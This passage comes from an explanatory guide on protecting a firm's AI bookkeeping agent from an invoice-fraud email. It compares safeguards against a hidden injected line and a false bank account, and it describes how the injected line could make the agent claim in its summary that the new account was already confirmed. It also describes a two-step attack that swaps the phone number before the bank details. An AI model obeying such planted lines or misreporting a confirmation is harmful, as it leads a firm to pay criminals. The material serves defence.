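| Human approval | Helps only if the approver ignores the claim | May catch it if the approver notices that the account is new |
| Call to the number on file | Shows that nobody confirmed the change | Exposes it, because the plumber hasn't changed banks |

Several safeguards can work against the hidden line, so a firm can still be protected if one of them fails. Far fewer work against the false account number. A rule about origin or a narrow permission can keep the agent from acting on the number, but neither can show whether the plumber has changed banks. If the firm simply hands the request to an employee who believes the email, the firm will still pay the criminal.

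The hidden line can still do harm indirectly, because the bookkeeper may skip the call if the agent writes in its summary that somebody has already confirmed the new account. The accounts software should therefore not save new bank details until an employee records who made the call, when, and to which number. The agent shouldn't be able to fill in that record.

The phone number on file needs the same protection as the bank account. Otherwise the criminal can send one email with a new phone number and another a month later with a new bank account. If the agent updates contact details by itself, a bookkeeper who follows the procedure and calls to confirm the new account will reach the criminal.

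The call has a cost when the request is honest, which it usually is. At five minutes each, the property company's 300 changes a month would take

300 × 5 = 1,500 minutes = 25 hours

The letting firm might make one such call a month. If the plumber has changed banks, the bookkeeper saves the new account with the date and marks the old one as replaced, so that the March details in an old thread aren't used again. If he doesn't answer, the bookkeeper holds the payment, even if the email says it is urgent, as a criminal's probably will. The delay may annoy an honest plumber, but the firm can pay him the next day.
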